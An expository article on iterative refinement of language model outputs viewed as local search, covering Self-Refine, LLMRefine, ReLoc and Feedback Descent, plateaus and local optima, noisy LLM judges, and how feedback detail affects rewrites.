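# Iterative refinement of language model outputs as local search

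## How repeated rewriting becomes a search problem

Iterative refinement is a way to get better text from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model writes a first draft, then repeatedly gets feedback and uses it to rewrite the draft. The feedback can come from the same model, a second model, a human editor or, for computer code, a set of tests.

Local search is an older idea from computer science, used for problems with too many candidate solutions to list. A local search program holds one complete candidate, changes it a little, and compares the result with the previous version. The textbook example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The program starts with any round trip, swaps two cities in the order of visits, keeps the swap if it shortens the trip, and repeats. It usually ends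 with a fairly short trip, but there is no guarantee that it is the shortest.

Repeated redrafting looks a lot like local search. The comparison is useful because people have studied the failures of local search for decades and found remedies for some of them. If a refinement loop is a local search, it should fail in the same ways. It should stop improving at certain drafts, for predictable reasons, and some changes to its design should help more than others. Experiments are needed to tell whether language models behave this way.

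### Draft, feedback, rewrite

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) established the early form of the loop. It uses a single model with three prompts and no additional training. The first prompt has the model write an initial output. The second has it give feedback on that output, with worked examples that steer the feedback towards a concrete action ("use the formula") and the exact phrase or line at fault. The third has it write a new version using the draft and the feedback. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the feedback contains a signal to stop.

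In one of the paper's examples, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback is that this brute-force approach is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. The rewritten program applies the formula in a single line.

Madaan and colleagues ran the loop for up to four rounds on seven tasks, with OpenAI models of the time, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over a single attempt. On a task that asks for a sentence containing 20 to 30 required words, the mean score rose from 29.0 for the first draft to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three rewrites. On a task that asks for faster code, it rose from 22.0 to 27.0, 27.9 and 28.8. The first rewrite produced more than half of the gain on both tasks.

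Madaan and colleagues tested whether the loop does better only because it gets more attempts. They compared the refined output with four independent first drafts from ChatGPT, and human judges preferred the refined output to all four. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the method among the ways to improve a model's answers by using more computation when it responds, without further training.

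The basic algorithm doesn't compare the new version with the old. Each rewrite replaces the previous one whether or not it is better, and the last one becomes the output. Madaan and colleagues recognized that a rewrite could improve one aspect of quality and worsen another, as when the model was inventing acronyms. For such tasks, they had the model give each aspect a numerical score and used the scores to help select the output.

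### The loop as a local search

Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) made the connection to local search explicit in *LLMRefine*. Their system refines translations, long answers to questions, and summaries. They trained a separate model to list the errors in a text, each with its location, type and severity, and a language model uses the list to rewrite the text. One rewrite often leaves some of the errors in place, so the system repeats the two steps. Xu and colleagues describe this process as a local search in which "every possible output is a state" and the goal is the state that the feedback model scores highest.

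A *state* is one complete text, so the search does not include the word-by-word process by which the model produces a draft. The *current state* is the draft the loop is working from, and a *move* is a step from that draft to a rewritten one. In LLMRefine, the language model supplies each move by drawing one rewrite at random from all those it might produce. The probabilities of these possible rewrites make up the *proposal distribution*.

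The *scorer* is whatever turns a text, or the feedback on it, into a number or a preference that the loop tries to improve. Xu and colleagues assume that some function can turn any form of feedback, even free prose, into a number. For translations, they count a major error as five and a minor error as one, so a translation with three minor errors scores better than one with a single major error.

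The *acceptance rule* then decides whether a proposed rewrite replaces the current draft. *Always accept* keeps every rewrite. *Greedy acceptance*, also called hill climbing, keeps a rewrite only if it scores strictly higher than the current draft. *Simulated annealing* sometimes keeps a lower-scoring rewrite, but less often as a temperature setting falls. Xu and colleagues tried all three. If the rule rejects a rewrite, the model samples another from the same draft.

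In these terms, basic Self-Refine is a local search that always accepts the new version. Although it has no selection step, the feedback still guides each change. When Madaan and colleagues replaced specific feedback with generic advice, the score on a task that reverses the sentiment of a review fell from 43.2 to 31.2, and with no feedback it fell to 0. The effect on code was much smaller, with scores of 27.5 for specific feedback, 26.0 for generic advice and 24.8 for no feedback. The salesman's program swaps cities without any such guidance and evaluates each swap only afterwards, by comparison. In a refinement loop, feedback can suggest the next change and, once converted to a number, can also be used to evaluate the result.

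Self-Refine differs slightly from the simplest kind of local search, in which the next move depends only on the current state. It keeps all earlier drafts and their feedback in the prompt to help the model avoid repeating its mistakes, so each new draft depends on that history as well as on the current draft.

A search can stall at a *local optimum* or on a *plateau*. Let *s*(*y*) be the score of a draft *y*, and *N*(*y*) the set of texts that one move can reach from it. The draft is a local optimum if no text in *N*(*y*) scores higher than *s*(*y*), although a higher-scoring text exists elsewhere. A plateau is a set of neighbouring drafts with the same score, so the score can't be used to choose between them.

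Self-Refine's results on school mathematics problems look very much like a plateau. The loop gained between 0 and 0.2 points, and Madaan and colleagues traced the failure to ChatGPT's feedback, which was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. If a scorer returns the same verdict for right and wrong solutions, the loop can't use it to tell which revisions are improvements. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose above 5 points.

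### A notice of twelve words

A small invented case shows how these parts interact. Residents of a building need a notice about a meeting, and the notice must give three facts: the day, the time and the room. The scorer gives one point for each fact and takes off one point for every word beyond twelve. The current draft is:

"Please note: the annual residents' meeting will begin on Monday at noon."

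That makes two facts in exactly twelve words, for a score of 2. The room is missing. A move may add or delete one two-word phrase, which gives the following choices.

| Move | Facts | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the draft alone | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Add "Room 4" | 3 | 14 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Delete "Please note" | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Delete "at noon" | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Add two words of filler | 2 | 14 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

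No score in the last column exceeds 2. Under greedy acceptance, the draft will therefore never change, however many proposals the loop generates, even though a notice that scores 3 exists.

If the acceptance rule also keeps ties, the draft without "Please note" replaces the longer one, even though its score is still 2. The shorter draft has ten words, two below the limit, so the next rewrite can add "Room 4". The notice then states three facts in twelve words and scores 3.

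Or leave the greedy rule in place and change the moves. Suppose the model may exchange one two-word phrase for another. Replacing "Please note" with "Room 4" then takes the notice from 2 to 3 in a single step, and greedy acceptance keeps it without difficulty. The text that was a local optimum a moment ago no longer is one, though not a word of it has changed and the scorer is the same. A draft is a local optimum only relative to a set of moves. (And relative to a scorer: had the limit been fourteen words, simply adding the room would have scored 3.)

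A stalled loop suggests that the available moves don't improve the current draft. A different kind of rewrite still might, so the draft isn't necessarily as good as the model can make it. With a language model, *N*(*y*) also has no clear boundary, because the model could in principle produce almost any text as its next version, although most have a vanishingly small probability. "No move improves the draft" can therefore only mean that no improvement turned up within the number of attempts allowed.

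The tied drafts in the example form what *When Gravity Fails*, a study of local search on logic problems, calls a bench, which is a plateau with exits to better states. On a closed plateau, every bordering state is worse, and a purely greedy search that arrives there cannot leave. The twelve-word notice is on a bench because no single move improves it, but a tied move leads to a draft that another move can improve. In the logic problems, benches tended to be much larger than closed plateaus. Most had plenty of exits, but a small fraction had very few, and a search could wander on those for a long time.

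A loop that accepts ties can wander. From the ten-word notice it might add "Room 4", but it might equally put "Please note" back without changing the score, and go round again. Teaching slides from the University of Washington (2016) recommend a cap on such sideways moves for this reason. The same slides show how quickly strict hill climbing can get stuck, using the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. From random starting positions, it solved 14% of boards and got stuck on the other 86% after only three moves on average, in a space of about 17 million arrangements. These results don't measure how often a language model's drafts will stall, but they show that a search can get stuck almost at once even in an enormous space.

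### Searching one word at a time

The idea of treating a whole text as a search state is at least two decades older than Self-Refine. In *Towards A Computational Model of Poetry Generation*, Manurung, Ritchie and Thompson (2000) proposed writing verse this way. Each state was a possible poem, and each move added, deleted or changed material, as in turning "John walked" into "John walked to the store". A score for features such as metre and rhyme determined which candidates were kept. They warned that giving a point for every alliterating word could fill the poem with ridiculous repetition.

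Local search appealed to the builders of these early systems because it allows a score for the text as a whole. The usual method of machine translation around 2012 built each sentence from left to right and discarded weak beginnings, which works only if one can judge a beginning on its own. It had no obvious way to account for a link between the first sentence of a document and the ninth. In *Document-Wide Decoding for Phrase-Based Statistical Machine Translation*, Hardmeier, Nivre and Tiedemann (2012) therefore kept a complete translation of the document at every step and improved it by hill climbing. Their moves replaced the translation of a phrase, swapped two phrases, or divided the source sentence into phrases differently. The program tried neighbours at random and took the first that scored higher. This avoided listing every neighbour, but Hardmeier and colleagues pointed out that without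 the full list, nobody can prove that a final state is locally optimal.

Later work limited each move to a single word. *CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) picks a word in a sentence at random and proposes to replace it, delete it, or insert another beside it. In principle, these moves can turn any sentence into any other, since one can delete every word of the first and then insert every word of the second. But a search guided by score is unlikely to take that route, because it passes through an empty sentence.

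Liu, Mou and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing by Simulated Annealing*, used much the same word edits to paraphrase sentences. They ran 100 steps of simulated annealing per sentence and returned the best-scoring version found. Annealing suits such small edits because turning one good sentence into another often produces a clumsy one along the way. In an example from Mou (2023), *Search and Learning for Unsupervised Text Generation*, the program starts with "What movie do you like most?" and reaches "Which movie do you think best?", which it later repairs by inserting "is the".

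Even so, the paraphrases mostly kept the grammatical structure of the original. Liu and colleagues attributed this partly to the difficulty of exploring the space of sentences and partly to a similarity measure that worked poorly on very different sentences. The notice gives an example of how the first problem can arise. Changing "the committee approved the plan" to "the plan won the committee's approval" one word at a time produces a broken sentence at nearly every step, and a scorer that rewards fluency will mark it down.

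Searching by small moves is also slow. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Text Generation by Learning from Search*, counted a few hundred edits and re-evaluations for each output sentence. They trained a language model on the results of the search so that it could write a comparable sentence in one pass. The trained model did better than the original search.

Once language models could rewrite a whole text, the number of steps fell sharply. The word-edit programs needed hundreds of proposals, while Madaan and colleagues stopped after at most four steps and Xu and colleagues after ten. A single step can now reorder a paragraph or replace "Please note" with a room number. But the older programs had a more explicit scorer. Liu and colleagues could score any sentence by multiplying three numbers, for preserved meaning, different wording and fluency, whereas a loop like Self-Refine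 often has only a paragraph of criticism to work from.

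## Turning feedback into a score the loop can climb

A paragraph of criticism can guide a rewrite, but a scorer is needed to determine whether the new draft is better than the old one.

Greedy acceptance uses only the order of two scores, so a scorer that rates every draft ten points too high works as well as an accurate one. (Simulated annealing also uses the size of the difference.) But the scorer must put close neighbouring drafts in the right order, and score them finely enough that they don't all tie.

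A scorer can be good at telling strong texts from weak ones and still be poor at guiding a refinement loop, where it mostly compares drafts with rewrites that closely resemble them. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found a similar problem when ranking systems. It had a language model repeat each of its ratings ten times. The uncertainty in the average ratings was small compared with the gap between the best and worst systems, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

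### Counting errors

Xu and colleagues built the error finder in LLMRefine from PaLM 2, a Google language model. They trained it on translations in which people had marked the errors, about 17,000 from Chinese into English and 35,000 from English into German. It lists errors in remarks such as "'A meal had been waiting' is a major mistranslation error." The score starts at 0 and drops by 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, with a floor of −25. The floor creates a plateau for very bad drafts, since a rewrite that reduces seven major errors to six still scores −25.

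Xu and colleagues checked the resulting scores against human ratings. The scores matched the human ratings on which of two translations was better, or on a tie, for 53.5% of pairs into English and 60.1% into German. The correlations with human scores were 0.52 and 0.39, respectively. Two other automatic measures did slightly worse on the pairs, so this was a good scorer for its time. It still differed from the human ratings on roughly 40% to 47% of pairs, although some of those differences were probably over ties.

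They also compared the marked passages character by character. On the full test set, people had also marked 29% of the characters that the model marked as errors (its precision). The model found 20% of the characters people had marked in the German translations and 36% in the English ones (its recall). This is a strict test, because a model can identify the right error and still lose credit for marking too long or too short a phrase. An alternative that prompts a language model, without training it, found 64% of the characters people had marked in German, but only 6% of what it marked was correct.

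A false alarm leads to a wasted rewrite, but a missed error can end the search, because LLMRefine stops as soon as the error finder detects nothing wrong. The draft then has the highest possible score, so better moves or a different acceptance rule can't help. On the 2022 test sets, the error finder flagged only 465 of 2,037 German drafts and 407 of 1,875 English ones. More than three quarters of the drafts therefore went through unchanged, and with recall this low, some of them must have contained errors.

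The problem gets worse as a draft improves. Suppose the model catches each error with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It will miss every error in a draft with three of them 34% of the time (0.7³), but a single remaining error 70% of the time. When the model does find errors, rewrites based on its error lists improved translations by more than 2 points on an automatic quality scale, and came within about 0.3 points of rewrites based on human lists.

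Error counts also produce ties. One Chinese sentence in the paper means "I've waited one and a half hours for one meal." The first translation, "A meal had been waiting for an hour and a half," has one major error and scores −5. The next four candidates also scored −5, including one identical to the first translation and one with the error message pasted into it. Greedy acceptance kept the first translation throughout. Simulated annealing always accepts ties, so it could move through these candidates, and it reached "A meal took an hour and a half to arrive," which scored 0.

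A finer scorer would have separated the tied candidates, but that helps only if it ranks the better ones higher. BLEURT, an automatic measure that gives decimal scores, scored them from 0.69 to 0.78 and put the one with the pasted error message last. However, the highest score went to "The meal had been waiting for an hour and a half," which has the same mistake as the original.

### Running tests on code

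For code, a loop can run the program and count the tests it passes. But programming problems often come with only two or three public tests, and a program tends to pass all of them or none. *Let's Revise Step-by-Step* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. One program uses a fast method that doesn't solve the problem in general, and another uses a correct method but has a few bugs. Both fail every test, so they get the same pass rate, although the second is much closer to a solution. In this example, a language model rates the first program 7 out of 10 and the second 5, because the first is efficient.

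Their system, ReLoc, divides local search into four components:

- **Drafting.** The language model writes several plans in plain language and a program for each. The system picks one program to start from.
- **Generating neighbours.** The model writes several revisions of the current program.
- **Evaluating candidates.** A scorer ranks the revisions.
- **Updating the current program.** The highest-scoring revision becomes the new current program.

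In the hill-climbing version, the model first proposes several strategies, such as "refactor loop", and writes one revision for each. The best revision replaces the current program even if it scores lower, which is looser than greedy acceptance. At the end, the system returns the best program found during the search. In the genetic version, the model receives two earlier programs as parents and tries to combine their strengths or fix their shared weaknesses. Each program can be a parent at most three times.

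The scorer is a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained to judge how many revisions a program is from a correct one. To make the training data, Lyu and colleagues started with incorrect programs and had a larger model write three revisions of each, then three revisions of every revision that was still wrong, up to five levels deep. They then gave each program *a* a revision distance γ(*a*):

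- γ(*a*) = 0 if the program passes all the tests, including private ones that the search never sees;
- γ(*a*) = ∞ if it is wrong and has no revisions below it;
- γ(*a*) = 1 + the smallest γ among its revisions otherwise.

A program that fails every test but has a correct revision gets a distance of 1. Lyu and colleagues compared each program with its parent, its own revisions and the other revisions of its parent, which gave 872,000 training pairs. The model learned a score *R* such that the probability of preferring *a* to *b* is σ(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. This trains the scorer on the comparisons that a local search has to make. The distance depends on which revisions the larger model wrote, so a program labelled ∞ might have been fixable on a fourth try.

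During the search, revisions that pass all the public tests take priority, and the trained model ranks them. If none passes, the model ranks all the revisions. Lyu and colleagues tested the system with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 268 problems from LiveCodeBench and 200 from TACO, a harder collection. Every method had about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems each method solved, starting from scratch and from a faulty program.

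| Method | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench, repair | TACO | TACO, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLoc, hill climbing | 38.4 | 33.4 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| ReLoc, genetic | 35.7 | 29.9 | 15.3 | 11.5 |
| Search over written plans | 32.7 | 31.3 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Tree search guided by pass rate | 32.1 | 27.3 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Best of several independent programs | 30.2 | 30.5 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Building a solution step by step | 25.6 | 20.4 | 6.8 | 3.7 |

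Hill climbing beat the earlier methods on all four tasks. The genetic version did best on TACO but did worse than two of the earlier methods at repairing LiveCodeBench programs. Lyu and colleagues suggest that easier problems mostly need small bug fixes, while harder ones benefit from combining ideas. Their explanation may be right, but a 2-point difference on TACO is only about four problems.

These methods differ in several ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of the scorer. A second experiment isolates it by keeping the same hill climber and changing only how it ranks the candidates.

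| Scorer | LiveCodeBench | TACO |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on public tests | 33.5 | 10.3 |
| Pass rate with extra tests written by a language model | 29.0 | 8.4 |
| Language model's rating of its own programs | 29.3 | 9.2 |
| General-purpose 27-billion-parameter reward model | 31.9 | 9.4 |
| 7-billion-parameter model trained on correctness | 35.9 | 9.7 |
| 7-billion-parameter model trained on revision distance | 38.4 | 13.3 |

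The last two scorers have the same architecture, so the gain between them, about seven more problems solved on each benchmark, comes from the training target. The extra tests made the score finer-grained but the results worse, perhaps because some of the tests were wrong. Replacing the revision-distance model with the plain pass rate lowered the LiveCodeBench result by 4.9 points, more than removing the initial plans (1.5), the revision strategies (2.5) or the test feedback in the rewriting prompt (3.6).

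### Choosing between two drafts

A judge can say which of two drawings is better even without a test to run or an obvious list of errors. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) builds a loop around such comparisons. The loop keeps the best version so far. A language model uses the collected criticism to propose a new version, and an evaluator picks the better of the two and gives a reason. If the new version wins, it replaces the old one and the loop clears the collected criticism. If it loses, the loop adds the reason to the criticism and the model tries again. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds or after several rounds in a row without improvement.

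Language models that compare two items can favour whichever comes first. For drawings, Lee and colleagues therefore had the judge compare each pair in both orders, and counted a win only if the two verdicts agreed. If they disagreed, the judge repeated the comparison, up to three attempts in total. This works well against a judge that always picks the first image, because its two verdicts never agree. It helps much less if the judge picks at random. The two verdicts then agree half the time, so the chance of a winner within three attempts is 87.5%. Half of those wins go to the new version, so it replaces the old one about 44% of the time, regardless of which is better.

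Such randomness is common. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two language models changed their preference between the same two responses about 14% of the time on average. The rate for one model on one reasoning question was 56%.

The drawings covered four subjects, such as a unicorn and a city skyline, in five styles. A language model judge picked the winners both during the loop and in the final comparison. After five rounds, the loop's images won every comparison with single-attempt images for 19 of the 20 combinations of subject and style. When the single attempt also had the judge's full criteria, the loop still won every comparison for 13 combinations, and its lowest win rate for any combination was 50%. The results show that the loop can produce images that this judge prefers, but people might choose differently.

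Lee and colleagues also used the loop to write prompts and design molecules. The prompts beat the better of two versions of GEPA, a specialised prompt optimizer, in three of eight cases. Each molecule's score combined a simulated estimate of how tightly it would bind to a protein with a measure of how drug-like it was. After 1,000 steps, the loop had found molecules that scored higher than any in a database of 260,155 for three of six proteins. In both tasks, though, the comparisons were based on a numerical measure, so only the drawings test what a loop can do with preferences alone.

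Preferences can also be circular. A judge might prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, and the loop could then cycle through the same three drafts while every step looked like an improvement. This can't happen when each draft has a fixed score.

### Asking a model for a rating

The simplest scorer is a language model that rates each draft, say out of 100. It works for almost any kind of text, but the same draft can get a different rating each time. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three models gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases on a benchmark of chatbot answers.

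*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) measured how consistently a judge scored outputs in a refinement loop that converted tables into structured text. The judge rated each of eight successive versions of 39 tables three times. All three ratings agreed in 68.6% of cases, and the average spread between the highest and lowest was only 2.6 points. But the same version or versions scored highest all three times for only 41% of the tables, because the versions were so close in quality that small amounts of noise changed the winner.

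The damage to a greedy loop is easy to calculate. Suppose each rating equals a draft's true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ, and the loop rates both drafts afresh at every comparison. If the rewrite differs from the current draft by Δ in true quality, the chance that it gets the higher rating is

P(accept) = Φ(Δ / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, uses this formula to analyse loops that keep whatever scores better.

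Say the noise is 3 points, one rewrite in five is truly 2 points better, and the other four are 2 points worse. That is a realistic mix. When Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were improvements. Averaging *k* ratings of each draft reduces the noise from σ to σ/√*k*, with these results:

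| Ratings averaged per draft | Better rewrites kept | Worse rewrites kept | Share of kept rewrites that are worse | Average true change per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 32% | 65% | −0.24 |
| 4 | 83% | 17% | 46% | +0.05 |
| 9 | 92% | 8% | 25% | +0.24 |
| 16 | 97% | 3% | 11% | +0.34 |

With a single rating per draft, the scorer is right about two times in three, but bad rewrites are so much more common than good ones that most of the accepted rewrites are bad. The text gets worse on average, even though every accepted rewrite looks like an improvement. With nine ratings per draft, the text gets better on average. Adding more ratings then helps less and less, because halving the noise takes four times as many, and even a perfect scorer would improve the text by only 0.40 points per proposal.

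The size of an apparent gain is also misleading. If a rewrite is worse than the current draft by one standard deviation of the noise in the difference between their scores, the loop accepts it only when the noise favours it by more than that. Hu and Tang calculate that the error in these accepted rewrites averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the loop records an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations when the draft has become worse by 1.

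In Hu and Tang's experiments, the loop tested each new instruction on a small set of questions and kept the best if it scored higher than the current one. With 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on 600 questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also led to better instructions for classifying questions, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but made no clear difference for school mathematics.

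Li found a similar benefit in a search for better programs, mostly for packing items into bins. The search compared the current program with each new one on a random sample of 1 to 64 problems. In six of seven settings, larger samples led to better programs after 150 steps. Li also derived a formula to predict how good the programs would become, but on bin packing it overestimated their quality when the language model edited the current program and mostly underestimated it when the model wrote a new one.

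Many loops rate each draft only once and store the result. If a draft gets a lucky rating, every later rewrite has to beat it. In one of Li's simulations, where the noise was as large as the natural variation in quality, the stored score was too high by 2.0 units after 32 evaluations and 3.6 after 8,192. But the inflated score also kept out bad rewrites, and the loop with stored scores ended with better candidates than the one that rated both the current draft and the rewrite afresh. It had no such lead in a 400-evaluation run with a real language model. A stored score may therefore be a reasonable basis for accepting rewrites, but it is a poor estimate of the final draft's quality.

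It makes sense to measure the scorer's noise before building the loop. *EvoRank* (2026), a study of automated search for ranking systems, recommends making one improved candidate by hand and checking that the scorer can detect the difference. For text, this could mean rating a draft ten times, fixing an obvious fault, and rating it ten more times. If the two sets of ratings overlap heavily, a single rating won't be enough to detect an improvement of that size. *Feedback Over Form* (2026), which used evolutionary search to arrange small models into systems for writing code, suggests averaging three to five runs. Its five-run averages were 5% to 7% lower than its single-run scores.

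Averaging ratings removes only random error. If a judge consistently rewards length, the longer draft will still get the higher average score after a hundred ratings. As *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out, stable scores need not match human judgments, and a loop can exploit a consistent error at every step.

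## Getting useful rewrites from the model

Even a perfect scorer can only choose among the rewrites the model produces. In the travelling salesman problem, the possible moves are easy to list. A trip through 20 cities has 190 pairs of cities to swap, so a program can try every pair and check whether any swap shortens the trip. There is no such list for a language model's rewrites, and the person building the loop can only make some rewrites more likely than others.

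### Neighbours without a list

The proposal distribution is *q*(*y′* | *y*, *f*), the probability that the model responds to draft *y* and feedback *f* with the rewrite *y′*. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) also describes a prompted model as a proposal distribution, in a system that creates mathematics questions by altering earlier ones. The prompt lists five kinds of change, such as inverting the task or asking for a different quantity, and discourages merely swapping the numbers. It serves the same purpose as the rule in textbook local search that defines the allowed moves, except that the model might not follow it.

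A loop that keeps only improvements depends on the total probability of the rewrites that score higher than the current draft:

*p* = the sum of *q*(*y′* | *y*, *f*) over all *y′* with *s*(*y′*) > *s*(*y*).

The *improvement probability*, *p*, is the chance that a single rewrite improves on the draft. If the model writes *k* independent rewrites of the same draft, the chance that at least one is an improvement is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

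The notice about the residents' meeting lacked a room number. Suppose that when the model is only asked to improve the notice, one rewrite in 50 scores better, because the model has to guess the room. Ten rewrites then have an 18% chance of including an improvement. If the feedback is "add that the meeting is in Room 4", perhaps half the rewrites will be improvements, and ten are almost certain to include one. The feedback therefore helps determine whether a draft is a local optimum, as does the set of allowed moves.

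The sampling temperature also changes the distribution. This setting is separate from the temperature in simulated annealing, although a loop can link the two. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so after a greedy loop rejects a rewrite, the same prompt produces the same rewrite again. Xu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 for their greedy loop. In their annealing runs, the sampling temperature started at 0.8 and fell by 10% per step, so later proposals varied less.

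The wording of the prompt can strongly affect the rewrites, in ways that are hard to predict. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models rewrite small programs that steer an agent around a grid. Each run had 300 steps and kept every valid rewrite without scoring it. They tried 50 wordings of the instruction, then ran four of them 30 times each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The table gives the average number of distinct programs per run, and the number of distinct structures, ignoring details such as "left" or "right".

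| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| No model: replace a random part with random code | about 270 | about 143 |

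The choice of model made at least as much difference. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 distinct programs in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced a new one at almost every step. Each combination of model and prompt had only one run, so the figures are rough. Gurkan and colleagues suggest running a prompt this way, without a scorer, before using it in a search.

Variety alone doesn't make rewrites useful, though. Random changes produced as many distinct programs as the best prompt, but most random changes to a good text make it worse. *EvoMO-SR* (2026), which searches for formulas to fit data, prompts a model to refine a formula "while preserving useful terms" and lets it add, delete or change anything. Replacing the model with random changes gave less accurate formulas on both datasets tested.

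Models also change some parts of an output more than others. In *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models* (2026), rewrites of a formula tended to keep the beginning and alter the end, whereas a textbook program picks the position to change at random. If something similar happens with prose, a weak opening paragraph could survive many rounds of general requests for improvement, and the obvious remedy would be feedback that names the opening.

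### How much to tell the model

Xu and colleagues compared four prompts for getting PaLM 2 (2023) to rewrite a draft translation. The first was just "Please improve your translation." The second added a score out of 100, and the third added only that the translation contained errors. The fourth gave the location, type and severity of each error. The model rewrote each draft once, at temperature zero.

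On the 2022 English-to-German test set, the bare request lowered the average quality score from 83.1 to 78.9, while the detailed list raised it to 83.5. This comparison is weaker evidence for detailed feedback than it looks, because the error finder detected nothing wrong in many of the drafts. The system left those drafts alone when it used the error list but rewrote them all after the bare request. The table shows the flagged drafts separately. Its last two columns, for long answers to questions and for summaries, measure overlap with a reference text.

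| What the model was told | English–German, all drafts | English–German, flagged | Chinese–English, flagged | Long answers, flagged | Summaries, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (First draft) | 83.1 | 77.0 | 66.1 | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| Please improve | 78.9 | 77.1 | 67.7 | 19.2 | 25.5 |
| Score | 83.2 | 77.2 | 67.5 | 21.9 | 26.4 |
| Contains errors | 83.3 | 77.9 | 67.6 | 21.6 | 26.0 |
| Location, type and severity | 83.5 | 78.6 | 68.8 | 26.1 | 28.1 |

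The bare request did no harm to the 465 flagged German drafts, so the whole loss must come from the other 1,572, which got worse by about 5.5 points on average. Most of the gap between the bare request and the other prompts comes from knowing which drafts to leave alone, and a yes or no is enough for that.

Detailed feedback helped on drafts that needed work. Compared with the yes/no flag, the error list added 0.7 points in German, 1.2 in English and 4.5 for long answers. In another test, on flagged translations from many systems, giving the location of the error added about 0.7 points over the flag for Chinese to English, and giving its type and severity each added a further gain. Professional translators also preferred the detailed version on the flagged German drafts. They chose it over the bare-request version in 39% of cases, chose the bare-request version in 16%, and had no preference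 in the rest. They preferred it only slightly to the version with only a score, by 33% to 27%.

The drop to 78.9 was partly due to the model. When Xu and colleagues repeated the test with an open model from Mistral, the bare request raised the German translations' score from 0.779 to 0.801 on a scale from 0 to 1. With detailed feedback, they scored 0.812.

One reason a bare request is risky for good drafts may be the kind of change it produces. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that rewrites based on a user's feedback make targeted corrections, while rewrites without feedback make broader changes of style. A correct translation has little to gain from a change of style, and each change could introduce an error. The two kinds of rewrite can also work in sequence. When a first rewrite without feedback had missed the user's complaint, a second rewrite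 with the feedback produced a version that the judge preferred. But the test used only cases where feedback was already known to work.

Newer tests support specific feedback when it comes from a reliable check. *GraphInstruct* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini generate graphs that had to satisfy a list of constraints, with up to three rounds of refinement. Compared with retrying without any check, telling the model only whether it had passed or failed raised the quality score by 0.046. Naming the category of the failed constraint added 0.008, and giving the expected and actual values added another 0.008. The pass/fail verdict provided about three quarters of the total gain.

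Detailed feedback helped more with database queries. In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026), feedback that judged the query as a whole gave 61.0% and 90.7% accuracy on two benchmarks. Naming the kind of mistake raised these figures to 64.7% and 92.5%. Pointing to the faulty part of the query raised accuracy further, but it also increased the average number of rewrites from 2.3 to 3.1.

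Feedback that is only a model's opinion can be worse than none. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on translations of parliamentary speeches in six language directions. Each model translated a sentence, received a score and comments from itself or one of the others, and revised its translation. The average quality score fell from 83.46 to 82.13, and to 81.40 when the model commented on its own work. In a smaller test, asking for a second attempt without giving feedback, which had made PaLM 2's results much worse, improved the translations by 0.39 points.

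They then varied the length of the comments while keeping the score, the main problem and the recommendation the same. For one German sentence about heart disease, the short version gave a score of 75, named the two phrases with the wrong meaning and recommended revising them. The long version also praised the opening, explained what was wrong with each phrase and justified the score. Rewrites based on short comments had an average quality score of 83.30, compared with 80.67 for long comments, and scored higher in all 42 combinations of model and language direction.

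The detailed feedback that Xu and colleagues used was also short, so their results don't necessarily contradict this one. For example, "'A meal had been waiting' is a major mistranslation error" gives a location and a type in ten words. The two studies agree if the useful detail is the location of the error, and the surrounding explanation leads the model to change things that were fine. Liu, Tomori and colleagues didn't test this possibility directly. Short comments might also work better because they resemble the instructions that models learn from in training.

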